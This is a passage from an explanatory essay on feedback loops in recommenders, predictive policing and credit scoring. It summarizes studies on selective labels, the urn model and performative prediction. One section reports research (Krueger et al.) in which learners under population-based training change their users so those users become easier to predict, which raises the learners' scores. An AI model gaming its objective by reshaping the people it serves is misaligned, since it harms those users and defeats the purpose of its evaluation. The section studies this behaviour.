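| None | 2.001 |
| Weights based on an item's popularity | 1.990 |
| Poisson factorization, a different rating model | 1.945 |
| An earlier correction for repeated rounds | 1.896 |
| CAFL | 1.818 |

CAFL's error was 9% lower than with no correction. But the conditions were favorable, since the top 100 items accounted for only about half of the recommendations and all unseen items had a known chance of appearing. If a service always shows its highest-scoring items, the others have no chance of appearing, and weighting cannot make up for their missing ratings.

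### Whether feedback makes users more alike

In the example of the two viewers, feedback leads to homogenization, where different users get increasingly similar recommendations. Krauth, Wang and Jordan measured this for pairs of users by dividing the number of items recommended to both by the number recommended to at least one. If two users each get ten films and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or about 0.33.

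In the environment based on real film ratings, ordinary retraining made recommendations more similar than training on random data did, and CAFL reduced the similarity. In the artificial environment, ordinary retraining made them less similar than training on random data did, and CAFL increased the similarity. Feedback therefore does not always homogenize recommendations, and correcting the data will not reliably prevent homogenization.

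Other simulations also disagree about whether individuals' consumption becomes more or less varied. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon shopping data and periodically retrained the recommenders. Individual users bought a wider variety of items over time, but purchases as a whole became concentrated on a few popular items. With some recommenders, users' purchases also became more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also used periodic retraining, but found that the variety of each individual's consumption fell over time with every recommender and dataset when the share of choices that followed recommendations stayed fixed. Whether individual variety rises or falls thus seems to depend on details of the simulation.

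An experiment on Netflix gives better evidence about a real service. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups among 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommendation algorithms in use at the start of the experiment, while the other got every improvement Netflix released. The improvements shifted recommendations and viewing from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, but the least popular half of the catalog hardly gained.

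The researchers measured concentration by summing the squares of the titles' shares, which gives 1 if everyone watches the same title and 0.1 if ten titles have equal shares. This index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, so users did not reject the less popular titles. Aridor and colleagues explain that recommenders recommend popular titles when they have too little data about others, and that better algorithms can learn more from the same data.

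This is strong evidence that improving a recommender does not have to concentrate viewing. It does not measure the effect of the feedback cycle, because both groups' algorithms learned from Netflix viewing data, and about 80% of that viewing comes from recommendations. Comparing an algorithm with no algorithm could also give a different result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, would reduce users' average engagement but spread it more evenly among the accounts they already follow.

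### Recommending at random

An operator could cut the path from the fitted preferences to the recommendations by picking every item at random. The ratings would then be free of the model's influence and need no weights. But the service would no longer use what it learned, so its recommendations would be poor.

Estimates from Netflix suggest how much a service could lose by recommending items at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) combines a model of viewers' choices with an experiment that randomly changed some recommendations. As Aridor and colleagues report, it estimates that subscribers would watch something on 4% fewer days if Netflix returned to the main type of algorithm from ten years ago. Replacing that older algorithm with a simple popularity ranking would have a similar economic effect, which Netflix once valued at more than $1 billion. Random recommendations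 would ignore even popularity, so the loss would probably be larger.

In the simulations, the model with random training data didn't require showing users random items, because the computer generated the random ratings separately. A real service would have to show random items to some users. A small random holdout would keep the number of those users low, as in the example with the three ads, but it would provide few ratings per item in a catalog of many thousands.

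### When recommendations change tastes

CAFL's graph treats true preferences as fixed. Krauth, Wang and Jordan suggest extending the model to let them vary over time. This could capture an interest in horror films that rises every October, but it would not separate that trend from an interest that the recommendations created.

If the graph had an arrow from each round's recommendations to the next round's true preferences, weighting could still correct for which items the system showed in the current round. But earlier recommendations would have changed the tastes of the people giving the ratings, so the ratings would not be blind labels. Replacing a missing rating with an old one would also be wrong, because the user might now rate the item differently.

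Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyze a model with such an arrow. Each user has a number for their interest in each item, and seeing the item can change it. In a simple version, the interest after each viewing is

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b.

If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.5 and b = 1, it approaches 2. If k is positive, the interest almost always grows without limit. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 becomes 1.1 after one viewing, 1.21 after two, and about 117 after 50.

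The main results allow for chance. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove two results for an item that the system keeps showing forever:

- **Weak degeneration** means that the interest keeps reaching new extremes, although it may return in between. Apart from a technical condition, this happens if there is some level at or above which another viewing always has a chance of raising the interest, and at or below which it always has a chance of lowering it.
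- **Strong degeneration** means that the interest moves away for good. This also requires a limit on how much one viewing can change the interest. In addition, very high interest must rise further on average, and very low interest must fall further, by at least some fixed amount per viewing.

Weak degeneration is a modest claim because a long enough run of chance events can produce it. Strong degeneration requires interest to keep reinforcing itself, so the conditions for it do not hold if people eventually tire of a topic they love.

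Jiang and colleagues also simulated recommenders that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each click or failure to click slightly changed the user's interest. The recommenders that tried to show what the user liked soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly did this faster than two that had to learn them. With random recommendations, interests still drifted, but much more slowly. Choosing items at random therefore removes the arrow from the model to what users see, but not the arrow from what they see to what they like.

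A little randomness sped up the drift in the recommender with exact knowledge, because it helped the system find the most self-reinforcing items. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift. The best remedies were continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which limits how often a user sees any one item. When the number of items grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped for the random recommender and the two that had to learn, but not for the one with exact knowledge.

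*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes a cycle with three arrows: what users engage with affects what the system shows, which affects what users think, which affects what they engage with. The paper found evidence for each arrow, but the effects were often small and the studies measured different things, so together the results did not provide evidence for a complete cycle. It also notes that the algorithm determines only the first arrow, while the other two depend largely on human psychology.

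A later experiment found an effect on both opinions and behavior. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The final sample had 4,965 people. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize policy issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility toward the other side.

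Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. One likely reason is that the algorithm had influenced whom they followed. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative political activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it.

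The algorithm influenced whom these users followed, so it still affects the contents of their chronological feed, though not the order, and the feed is not a clean holdout. A holdout for measuring or training would have to start before people were first exposed to the algorithm, or the earlier influence would remain in the data. The evidence that opinions changed is good because the assignment was random. It is less certain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects, since the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. The results may also be specific to X in 2023.

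### Learners that gain by changing their users

A recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning algorithms do the latter. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the algorithm does not learn to act on it, for example because training rewards only immediate results.

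One test is a repeated game in which a learner can cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its score by half a point in the current round but lowers its score by a full point in the next. A learner whose training counts only the current round should defect, which is the intended behavior. If it cooperates, it is giving up points now to improve its future situation. In another test, a predictor can make one number easier to predict later by predicting another badly now.

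Ordinary training almost always led to the intended behavior. A second setup added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed their present scores. Each learner's own training still did not reward future gains, but the selection favored learners that had created better conditions for themselves. In a causal graph, this adds a path from a model's outputs through its later users to the choice of which model survives.

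Population-based training was not the only cause. Q-learning, a common algorithm, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without it, but only from a particular starting point.

Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The researchers ran 20 learners at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. Greater accuracy did not fully explain the extra change, because among learners with the same accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. The simulation's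 rules guaranteed some change with either method, so the experiment shows that population-based training can increase the change, not that it creates it.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its users easier to predict then leaves the benefit to the next one. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some runs with small populations. In the news recommender, it had no noticeable effect on how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies develop different users, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. Real groups of users would differ in the same way. (Another approach is to use a training signal that ignores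 the consequences of the output.)

Companies also select among recommenders by comparing versions in live experiments and keeping the one with the best results. If the measure is how many users stay or how much they watch, a version could win partly by changing its users or driving some away. None of the live studies described here tested for this.

Another problem with live experiments is that they often favor the existing recommender, as Zheng and Zhao (2025) report from the gaming platform Roblox in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. That recommender has shaped the data on which the company evaluates new versions, and it serves most of the users. A recommender corrected with a method like CAFL could therefore look worse in a small test than it would after a full release. Giving each version its own users and training data would make the comparison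 fairer, but a version with few users would have less data to learn from.

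## Police patrols: records that exist only where officers were sent

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime is likely so that police can patrol there. The forecasts come from police records, and a crime enters those records only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it. Because officers discover crimes where they patrol, each forecast influences the data behind the next one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that in a simple model this cycle can end with every patrol in one area, even if another area has almost as much crime. Studies of real patrols suggest that the strength and even the direction of the feedback depend on the type of crime.

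### Discovered and reported incidents

The unrolled graph for discovered incidents is:

forecast 1 → patrols 1 → discovered incidents 1 → record 1 → forecast 2 → patrols 2 → …

In every round, crime has an arrow to discovered incidents. Crime also reaches the record through resident reports (crime → resident reports → record), a path that does not pass through the patrols. Discovered incidents are selective labels because they exist only where officers were sent, but resident reports can come from areas that no officer visited.

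The importance of each path depends on the crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%. But drug possession rarely has a victim to call the police, so its records depend much more on where officers look.

PredPol is one of the best-known forecasting tools. Almost 60 US cities used it in 2015, according to Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*. It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and predicts a crime rate for each box:

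predicted rate = background rate + Σ θω × e^(−ω × days since incident)

The sum runs over the incidents recorded in that box. If θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, each incident adds 0.02 to the predicted daily number of crimes at first and about 0.007 after ten days. The formula has no term for how often officers patrolled the box, so it cannot distinguish a box with more crime from one with more patrols.

The Los Angeles police later abandoned PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica, but their strategic plan for 2019–2021 still prioritized data-driven policing. Other forces have their own tools. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example.

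### Drug records in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared the Oakland police's 2010 drug records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. In the survey-based estimates, drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. The forecasts reproduced the pattern of earlier policing. This result involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records.

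To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included these extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and other locations grew larger than it did without them. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm reacts if patrols find more crime, but not how much more they find in practice.

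PredPol objected that it uses neither drug offenses nor arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. The study's records also included incidents without an arrest. The feedback result would hold even if the survey estimates were wrong, because the extra crimes officers discover in targeted areas would make any record unrepresentative. This answers the objection to the mechanism, but the effect would be weaker for crimes that officers rarely discover themselves, such as burglary.

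The Markup (2021) investigated PredPol's actual forecasts, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* reports that they were often orders of magnitude higher in neighborhoods that were not mostly white. Feedback could have contributed to this difference, but so could biased records from before the software arrived or real differences in crime.

### The urn model

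Ensign and colleagues represent the forecasting system as an urn of red and black balls. There is one officer and there are two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in A and black balls for those in B, so the proportion of red balls is the system's current estimate of A's share of crime. Each day has three steps:

1. The system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that color, and puts the ball back.
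2. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the system adds another ball of the same color. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. On average, the urn then keeps its current mix, even if that mix is uneven. If 70% of the balls are red, the officer goes to A 70% of the time, so on average 70% of new balls are red. The proportion of red eventually settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final proportion is equally likely. If it starts with 30 red and 10 black, the final proportion of red is 75% on average, so an old imbalance in the records tends to persist even though the crime rates are equal.

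If the crime rates differ, the proportion does move in a consistent direction. Suppose the officer discovers an incident on 10% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B. B has two thirds of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues assume that it should therefore get two thirds of the patrols. If p is B's current share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

0.2p / (0.2p + 0.1(1 − p)).

With 50 balls of each color, B gets two thirds of the new balls, which is correct. But once B has two thirds of all the balls, it gets 80% of the new ones, because the officer now goes there more often and also finds more on each visit. B's share of new incidents is always higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising toward 100%.

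Ensign and colleagues prove that any difference in crime rates, even 10% versus 11%, sends all patrols to the area with the higher rate with probability 1. However, the proof concerns the limit after infinitely many days. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each color and one ignores chance fluctuations, B's share reaches 90% after about 4,400 new incidents when the rates are 10% and 20%, but takes more than a trillion when they are 10% and 11%. A small difference would therefore not produce such an extreme result within any realistic period in this basic model.

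Discarding old incidents speeds up the process, because each new one then has more influence. PredPol trains on a limited period, so Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% after every round of their simulations. They took the starting records and drug-use estimates from the Oakland study. When they paired the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the one with more should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

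### Filtering the discovered incidents

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents before they enter the training data. When the officer finds an incident, the system draws a second ball and records the incident only if the two balls have different colors. An incident found in A therefore enters the data with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and an incident found in B enters with a probability equal to A's share.

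Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 90% of patrols. In 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. In the example with rates of 10% and 20%, the filter has this effect:

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new incidents without the filter | B's share with the filter |
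|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 67% | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% | 67% |

In the Oakland simulations, the filtered urn approached the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the data for PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. In 300 simulated one-year runs without the filter, its forecasts varied widely and did not settle at the correct shares. The filtered forecasts fluctuated around those shares but were still noisy.

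The filter is a form of adjustment, so the forecast still determines where officers go. In the example with equal crime rates, the filter discards 82 of 100 incidents. A department could instead keep all 100 and divide each one by the probability that officers patrol its area, as CAFL does for recommendations.

Either method requires the true probability that officers patrolled each area, and every area must have some chance of a patrol. The forecast does not provide that probability if officers do not follow it. The department that Jabri studied did not record where its patrol cars went, so it could not have checked whether officers followed a forecast. Officers must also be equally likely to notice a crime in each area. If they stop and search more people per visit in one neighborhood, they will find more crime there, and the filter will treat this as a higher crime rate.

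### Adding resident reports

Most forecasting systems use resident reports as well as discovered incidents. In the urn model, reports from both areas arrive every day, wherever the officer went. Suppose reports perfectly reflect the crime rates of 10% and 20%, and reports and discoveries have equal weight. B's share then settles where its share of new balls equals its share of patrols:

p = (0.1 + 0.1p) / (0.2 + 0.05p), so p ≈ 73%.

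This is higher than the correct 67%, but far from 100%. The stable point is 91% if discoveries have a weight of 90%, and 67.1% if they have a weight of 6%. Accurate reports can therefore make the feedback almost negligible for crimes that officers seldom discover. Filtering only the discovered incidents would remove the remaining error.

Residents do not report all crimes equally often. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite US survey figures in which victims reported 63% of robberies but 38% of simple assaults. They also simulated crime in Bogotá, using survey data on how often people in each district were victims of crime and reported it. A model trained only on victims' reports moved some predicted hot spots from districts with high crime and little reporting to districts with more reporting.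 This bias arises without feedback from patrols, and filtering discovered incidents cannot correct it. A department would need separate estimates of reporting rates, which usually require large surveys.

Resident reports can also depend on patrols. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that people were more willing to report crimes when they saw the police as just and legitimate. If patrols change that view, the graph needs the path patrols → trust → resident reports. Jabri also found that when police received PredPol boxes as targets, calls about gunshots rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49. Residents may call more readily when officers are nearby, or the officers may have made the calls themselves.

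### Evidence from real patrols

A randomized trial in Los Angeles provides some evidence on arrests. From 2011 to 2013, police in three divisions received a daily map of 20 target boxes. A random draw decided whether they received the map made by PredPol's algorithm or the one made by a human analyst. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. But the algorithm's boxes had more crime, and their arrests per crime were similar to those in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third. The racial and ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of boxes.

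The study had authors with ties to PredPol, but its random assignment is a strength. It shows that replacing analysts with the algorithm did not noticeably shift arrests toward minorities. It does not test for runaway feedback, because both groups had targeted patrols and the algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts, not arrests. Akpinar and colleagues describe an experiment in Pittsburgh with only four arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols. If patrols produce so few arrests, feedback through arrests is unlikely to be strong.

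Patrols may also prevent crime, an effect the urn model omits. Jabri studied a change in November 2019, when a large US jurisdiction added two types of burglary to its PredPol forecasts. The software kept calculating the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers, so Jabri could compare them with the boxes officers had received before the change. Sending a box to officers reduced recorded serious property and violent crime there by nearly 30%, with no sign that the crime had moved nearby. Jabri also found weaker evidence that traffic incidents, which officers mostly discover themselves, increased.

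For serious crime, the feedback then works in the opposite direction from the urn model. More patrols lead to fewer recorded crimes and a lower next forecast, as with the drivers who avoid a predicted traffic jam. The record understates the crime the area would have without patrols. For traffic incidents, more patrols can raise the next forecast if the model uses those records. The size of the preventive effect is uncertain. *Police Patrols and Crime* (2018) used officers' GPS data from more than 6,000 areas and found no fall in crime when patrols increased.

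Feedback can also arise without a sophisticated algorithm. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol with ordinary hot spot maps over 300 simulated days. Patrols became more concentrated with both methods. PredPol usually treated Black and White neighborhoods more equally on average, but its bias grew faster, and in some settings both methods sent too many officers to White neighborhoods. The simulation assumed that each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so it is better evidence about the direction of the feedback than about its size.

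### Officers who override the forecast

A commander can reject a forecast and send officers elsewhere. But even if commanders ignored every forecast, their own choices would still determine which incidents officers discovered. If they used the resulting records to plan the next patrols, the same cycle would run through their beliefs:

commander's belief → patrols → discovered incidents → record → commander's next belief

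*Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary study of how well officers correct for such records. In it, 182 Colombian police captains saw the number of crime reports from two fictitious neighborhoods and could see what share of crimes residents reported in each. They earned money for guessing which neighborhood had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a rate of 50% imply 200.

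The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighborhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when it did not. More than a third chose not to look at the reporting rates, although they could see them for free. In one version, patrolling a neighborhood raised its reporting rate in the next round, and one group of neighborhoods started with higher rates. In that version, 37% of captains overestimated crime in the same places in a self-reinforcing pattern.

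González and colleagues also gave the captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, but the advice did not improve their predictions on average. Captains who already made this correction followed the advice, while those who did not tended to override it. The task was much simpler than planning real patrols, but the result suggests that commanders can undo a statistical correction if they are allowed to override the algorithm.

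A commander could weaken the cycle by assigning some patrols at random and training the model only on what those patrols discover. These patrols would be a holdout, and in the urn model their records would approach the true crime rates without any filter. They would have to cover every area, including those where the department expects little crime. If the other patrols deter crime, the random patrols will find less crime in the areas the forecast targets.

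## Loan decisions: missing repayments and borrowers who respond to the score

Lenders use credit models to decide whom to approve and what interest rate to charge, and they train later models on how borrowers repaid. Here, an applicant's score means the predicted probability of default, so a high score is bad for the applicant. The score can affect its own training data along two paths:

score 1 → approval 1 → record 1 → model 2

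score 1 → interest rate 1 → repayment 1 → record 1 → model 2

The lender uses the score to approve loans and set interest rates. Approval determines whose repayment the lender sees, and the interest rate can change whether a borrower repays. Applicants may also respond to the model before they get a score, by changing the features it uses. Approving some applicants at random lets the lender see repayments it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't address defaults caused by a high interest rate.

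### Repayments that nobody observes

The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans, where loan officers had made all the past decisions. If a new model would have rejected someone the officers approved, D'Amour could check whether that person had repaid, but this wasn't possible for people the model would have approved and the officers rejected, because they never received loans.

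Few lenders know how much approved and rejected applicants differ, because measuring this means lending to people they would normally reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way.

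Monedo usually approved 20–40% of applicants. If the random sample came from the same population, these figures imply that 73–84% of rejected applicants would have failed to repay. The model was therefore useful, but roughly a fifth of the people it rejected would have repaid.

Testing a model only on approved borrowers makes it look too accurate. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test suggested that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure for new applicants was 21%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that these tests also misrepresent how fairly a model treats different groups.

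A model can stay wrong about a group indefinitely. Suppose it predicts that people without a credit history will default. The lender rejects them, no repayment contradicts the prediction, and the next model repeats it. The rejected applicants also cannot build the credit history that would improve their scores. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) calls this censoring and reports that about 26 million people in the United States are in this position. Censoring can start with unrepresentative data or errors in the records. It can also start when a lender tightens its standards once, such as during a recession, because later models have no data on the people it excluded.

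Chien and colleagues simulated a lender with 100 new applicants in each of 12 periods. About 15% of applicants belonged to a group whose successful repayments were missing from the first training set. In the basic version, retraining never led to an approval in this group, whereas a lender that started with representative data approved 59% of the group. The problem was hard to detect from cases with known outcomes, where the model trained on the incomplete data ranked a random repayer as safer than a random defaulter 80% of the time. In the whole population, it did so only 67% of the time.

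### Approving some applicants at random

Suppose a lender earns $150 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $600 on a default. It breaks even if 20% of borrowers default, since 0.8 × 150 = 0.2 × 600. Each year, 1,000 people without a credit history apply. The lender rejects them all because the model predicts that 30% would default, when only 12% actually would.

The lender now approves 100 of the 1,000 at random. On average, 12 of them default. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the lender can be fairly confident the true rate is below 20%. Lending to this group earns an average of 0.88 × 150 − 0.12 × 600 = $60 per loan, or $60,000 a year if the lender approves all 1,000. If the model's predicted 30% default rate had been correct, the test would have lost an average of $75 per loan, or $7,500 in total.

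The random approvals are a holdout that cuts the path from the score to the record for these 100 people. When the lender retrains, it should count each of them ten times so that they represent the whole group.

Approving rejected applicants at random works less well when the censored group is small. Chien and colleagues consider a lender that approves 1% of rejected applicants at random, when only 1% of those it rejects belong to the censored group. With 100 rejections per period, it would take 100 periods on average to get one repayment record from the group, and one record would not be enough to correct the model. In their simulation, where the group was larger, approving 1% at random raised the group's approval rate from zero to 15% over the 12 periods, still far below the 59% with representative data.

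Some borrowers are harmed too. In the example, 12 people default on loans that the lender would otherwise have refused, which damages their credit records. Some of them may have accepted because they took the approval as a sign that they could afford the loan. A lender can reduce the damage by testing people with smaller loans or lower credit limits, as *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes. Repayment of a small loan is less reliable evidence, however, because the same person might still default on a large one.

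There is little public evidence on what such exploration costs real lenders. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated a related problem, choosing how to collect debts, and found that making 8% of the decisions at random lowered the system's performance measure by about 0.5%. The simulation did not evaluate the effect on cash from debts settled in full. Debt collection also differs from lending because the collector already has a relationship with every debtor.

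### Guessing the missing repayments

Most lenders estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, rather than approving people at random. This estimation is a form of adjustment. Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten ways to train a model on Monedo's data, testing each resulting model on the random sample. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter gave the worst model. Their own method adds guessed outcomes only for rejected applicants who are neither too different from approved borrowers nor almost identical to them. It reduced the share of bad loans among approvals from 23.9% to 22.1%.

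Guessing the missing outcomes was more useful for testing models. For each rejected applicant, the researchers drew a random outcome using the default probability from an earlier model. They then calculated the new model's accuracy and averaged it over many draws. When they ignored rejected applicants, their estimate of the model's ranking accuracy was off by about 12 percentage points, and this method reduced the error to about 1 point. They estimate that using it to choose how many applicants to approve could raise profits by about 8%.

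Both methods guess outcomes using a model trained on approved borrowers. If that model is wrong about people without a credit history, the guesses will repeat the mistake. The same caution applies to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which uses predicted outcomes for rejected applicants to check whether a lender treats groups equally over time.

### Data that depend on the model

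Even a complete record of repayments would reflect the interest rates that earlier scores led to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write the distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using model θ. In the notation of interventions, it is the distribution under do(model = θ). Retraining then follows the rule

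θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ),

where the loss measures prediction error. The theory distinguishes two kinds of model:

- **A stable point** has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces.
- **An optimal point** has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate that these can differ, and the same mathematics applies to two groups of borrowers. Suppose a borrower given a score of s defaults with probability 0.6 + 0.2s in the riskier group and 0.2 + 0.2s in the safer group. The loss is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment.

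| | Riskier group: score | Riskier group: defaults | Safer group: score | Safer group: defaults | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal point | 83.3% | 76.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable scores are correct for both groups, but the optimal scores, which are wrong for both, have a lower loss. This is because they move the default rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A lender that minimized this loss would overstate the riskier group's risk and cause extra defaults. "Optimal" means only that the scores minimize the chosen loss, so a lender that cared about profits or defaults would have to include them in that loss.

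### Why retraining can converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss must curve upward. When γ is small, the loss can be nearly flat around its lowest point, so a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

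If two lenders use models a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, this moves its lowest point by at most (εβ/γ)d. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks in every round, as it did for the film site, where it halved. With ε = 0.1, β = 4 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.4, and after five rounds at most about 1% of the original distance remains. The same argument applies to the distance between a model and the stable point.

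If the condition fails, there may be no stable point. In one of the paper's examples, an event happens if the model gives it a probability below 50% and does not happen otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1. No weaker limit on ε would guarantee convergence in every case, but some systems may converge without meeting the condition.

The condition also ensures that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves. A stable point is therefore nearly optimal for prediction if the model hardly affects the data.

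The theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data. This leaves out recessions and borrowers whose finances slowly worsen because of earlier high rates. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to data that change partly because of the model and partly for other reasons, and tests several retraining methods on credit data.

### Applicants who change their features

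Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with real credit records. They used 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and ten features. Applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant weighed a lower score against the cost of changing a feature, which led to the rule

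new feature = old feature − ε × the model's weight on that feature.

If a feature has a weight of 0.5 and ε is 0.2, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.1 standard deviations. These changes do not affect whether anyone defaults; they only make applicants look safer. The causal path runs from the model to the measured features and then to the record.

Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large, because each new model changed the weights and applicants adapted again. A second method, which adjusted the model slightly in each round instead of refitting it, also converged when ε was small, although none of the tested values met the theoretical condition for that method. The simulation started from real data but assumed the response rule, so the results do not show how strongly actual applicants respond.

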